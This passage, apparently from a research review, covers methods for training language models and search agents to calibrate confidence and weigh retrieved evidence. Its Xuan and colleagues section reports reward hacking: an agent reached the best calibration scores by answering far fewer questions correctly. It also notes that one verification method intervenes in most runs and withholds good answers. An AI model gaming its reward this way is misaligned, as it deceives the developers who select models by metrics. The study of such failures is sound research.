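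loss = −p̂ log c − (1 − p̂) log(1 − c)

If the model succeeds four times out of ten, the loss is lowest at a confidence of c = 0.4, where it is 0.67. Overconfidence raises the loss sharply, to 2.77 at c = 0.99.

Training greatly improved the newborn's case from earlier in the report, in which only a biopsy settles the diagnosis:

| Evidence supplied | Success rate | Confidence before | Confidence after |
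|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| History and physical examination | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| History and X-ray | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The average squared error on this case fell from 0.255 to 0.022. Across four models and three datasets, the average correlation between changes in confidence and changes in success rose from 0.36 to 0.54, compared with 0.39 for Platt scaling. Training only with complete evidence gave worse results on every measure, so the variety of evidence mattered.

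SuffiCE changes only the model's confidence, but this can still improve a system that declines to answer when confidence is low. On medical exam questions, accuracy on the half where the model was most confident rose from 65.4% to 74.0%. However, Li and colleagues tested only incomplete or irrelevant evidence, not false passages. The same procedure could include false passages, since its target is just how often the model answers correctly.

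Xuan and colleagues trained search agents to state better confidences while also learning to answer. Their first reward combines correctness with a Brier penalty. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, then

reward = y − λ(q − y)²

With λ = 1, an agent that is right with probability p and reports confidence q = p has an expected reward of p². At p = 0.3 this is 0.09, compared with 0 for a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence, so the agent has only a weak incentive to try hard questions. With λ = 1/3, the expected reward for the same attempt rises to 0.23.

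Their second reward keeps right and wrong answers further apart:

- right answer: 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)
- wrong answer: −β₂q²

A right answer now earns at least 1, and a wrong one never earns more than 0. If β₁ and β₂ are equal, the agent still does best by reporting its true chance of being right. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B on Natural Questions:

| Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
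|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Brier penalty, λ = 1 | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.941 |
| Brier penalty, λ = 1/3 | 44.5% | 0.307 | 0.677 |
| Separated rewards | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.699 |

The agent with the lowest calibration error and the highest AUROC was also the least accurate by far. Xuan and colleagues call this reward hacking. A developer who selected agents by calibration alone would have chosen this agent over one that answered twice as many questions correctly.

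The separated rewards mostly improved the models' confidence estimates. Accuracy on Natural Questions rose by 8.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B but hardly changed for Qwen3-4B. None of the tests used planted false results, so they don't show whether the agents became harder to mislead.

In Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, the training does involve false passages. NOVA teaches three rules for answering from retrieved documents:

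- If the passages contradict one another, rely on closed-book knowledge.
- Ignore passages that have nothing to do with the question.
- If no passage helps, rely on closed-book knowledge.

The model first judges each passage and the set as a whole, then gives an answer and a confidence. The researchers sampled several responses per question. They kept a response only if its judgments were correct, its reasoning followed the rules, and its confidence was close to 100% for a right answer or 0% for a wrong one. They fine-tuned each model on about 2,000 of its own responses.

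On four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, NOVA reduced the average calibration error from 0.405 to 0.296 and raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.73. Putting the rules in the prompt without training reduced the error to 0.350, which is about half of NOVA's improvement. Training on the answers and confidences without the written judgments gave no average improvement. So the models benefited from assessing the passages explicitly, which fits the earlier finding that models resist false facts better after writing down what they know.

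Liu and colleagues present NOVA mainly as a way to improve confidence, and average accuracy held steady or rose in three of the four models. Its first rule is also a crude substitute for weighting, because it gives conflicting passages no weight, even if one comes from a much better source. In training, a false passage always appeared alongside a true one, so the examples did not include the standard case in knowledge-conflict experiments, a single false page with nothing to contradict it.

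### Training the update

In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to train models to weight evidence using credibility labels. They found that existing models made poor use of such labels in a prompt. On a four-option news quiz that mixed real and fake articles, labels raised ChatGPT's score from 0.231 to 0.408 but lowered LLaMA-2-70B's from 0.430 to 0.279.

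They therefore built about 15,000 training examples in which each document or sentence had a label of high, medium or low credibility. They gave GPT-3.5 the right answer to each question and had it write an explanation that used both the labels and the content. They then trained models to produce these explanations. Mistral-7B trained this way scored 0.613 on the quiz, compared with 0.315 for the ordinary Mistral-7B-Instruct with the same labels.

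This method greatly improves the answers. But real articles in the quiz were labeled as having high source reliability and fake ones as having low, so following the label was nearly always right. The result shows that a model can learn to use accurate labels, but not that it gives the right weight to a source that is correct 70% of the time. Su and colleagues' training with swapped labels, described earlier, had the opposite aim, which was to keep labels from affecting the verdict.

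Bayesian teaching, which trains a model on the choices of an ideal Bayesian reasoner, comes closer to teaching how much a model should update on evidence. In the flight recommendation task described earlier, it brought Gemma-2 9B closer to the ideal assistant than training on users' true choices did, but that task included no unreliable source.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied both imitation and reinforcement learning in a setting where they knew the correct update exactly. They trained tiny language models from scratch on 9 million text games. In a typical game, a key opens a locked chest 80% of the time. In a small share ν of games, the lock has changed, the key never works and a hammer does. After k failures with the key, the probability that the lock has changed is

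π(k) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2ᵏ)

With one attempt left, the key works with probability 0.8 × (1 − π) and the hammer with probability π, so switching to the hammer is better once π is above about 0.44. For ν = 5%, π passes this threshold after the second failure.

The player in the training games switched to the hammer with probability π(k), so a model that imitated it perfectly would do the same. The models came very close. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded only winning, then changed their choices:

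| Situation | Bayesian probability of a changed lock | Chose the hammer, before | Chose the hammer, after | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ν = 5%, one failure | 21% | 22% | 10% | Key |
| ν = 5%, two failures | 57% | 56% | 77% | Hammer |
| ν = 30%, one failure | 68% | 67% | 84% | Hammer |

Reinforcement learning improved the choices in both directions and closed 74–95% of the gap in reward between the original models and the best possible policy. But it also moved the choice probabilities away from the Bayesian ones, because a player who wants to win should always take the better option. SuffiCE, by contrast, improves the confidence without changing the answer. An agent that should both choose well and report its uncertainty needs a separate measure of confidence or a reward that covers both.

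Reinforcement learning also failed completely with models that almost never switched before training. The algorithm compares attempts at the same problem in groups, and the model learns to switch from a group only if at least one attempt in it switches and wins. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that the expected number of such groups predicted whether the model would learn during a run. The chance was 10% with about 10 groups, 50% with 35 and 90% with 80.

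For example, suppose each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching and winning. A group of 16 attempts then has a 1.6% chance of containing a success, so a run with 6,400 groups would have about 102 successful groups on average, which should be plenty. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the average falls to about 10, and the run will probably fail. In failed runs, switching became even rarer because the key kept earning rewards.

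This doesn't obviously explain why reinforcement learning helped so little in Yang and colleagues' experiments. Their untrained models already avoided the wrong answer in 17–33% of cases, so resistance was not especially rare. The tiny models also learned from their own failed actions, which are easier to recognize than false statements on a web page. In a preliminary test, OLMo-3-7B, an ordinary pre-trained model, switched less readily when its prior was stronger, but it could not yet play whole games reliably enough for the full experiment.

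### New sources and working tools

Methods that assign a reliability to each source need information about every new source. RA-RAG used 200 test questions for each of its simulated datasets, and it has trouble with specialized topics that few other sources cover. Its estimates also go out of date, so if someone hacks a reliable account, the account keeps its high weight until the next update.

Credibility-aware training generalizes better in one respect. Its training labels were based on how well a document matched the question, but the trained models could also use labels based on a source's reliability. The method still requires someone to supply accurate labels.

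The methods that train confidence do not keep a record of sources, so a new website poses no special problem for them, but a new subject may. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on hospital cases and tested it on medical exam questions, the squared error fell from 0.268 to 0.189, compared with 0.107 for training on exam questions. When they trained it on exam questions and tested it on hospital cases, the error rose from 0.124 to 0.167. In both tests, confidence followed changes in the evidence slightly better than before, but its overall level was wrong for the hospital cases.

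NOVA's training used artificial passages, but it still cut average calibration error from 0.49 to 0.30 with an ordinary retriever. Xuan and colleagues trained their agents on an old copy of Wikipedia. These agents were also better calibrated than ordinary agents on live web search, and their accuracy stayed within 0.8 points of the ordinary agents' accuracy.

A change in the sources or tools breaks the condition that ToolChain-CRC's guarantee depends on. Opoku and Banahene offer an approximate bound for such cases, with a margin that grows as new runs differ more from the old ones. In their audit, the median margin after a shift was 0.675, while the actual risk was 0.003. Users can take a bound this loose as a warning that the old data no longer apply, but not as proof that the agent is safe.

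ToolChain-CRC also has the most obvious drawback when tools are right, because every needless intervention delays or withholds a good answer. It intervened in 68–90% of runs in the simulations and retrieval tests, excluding the scripted pipeline. Those conditions were deliberately difficult, and a system with dependable tools could presumably intervene much less.

RA-RAG's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. With 1,000 sources, querying each one would take 1,000 model calls per question. Stopping at four relevant sources cut this to about 9 calls, and accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

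How often NOVA loses correct answers depends on the model's closed-book knowledge. If a correct page and an incorrect one disagree about this morning's news, NOVA's first rule makes the model rely on its memory, which can't contain the answer. The model may then report suitably low confidence, but it has discarded the correct answer that the search found.
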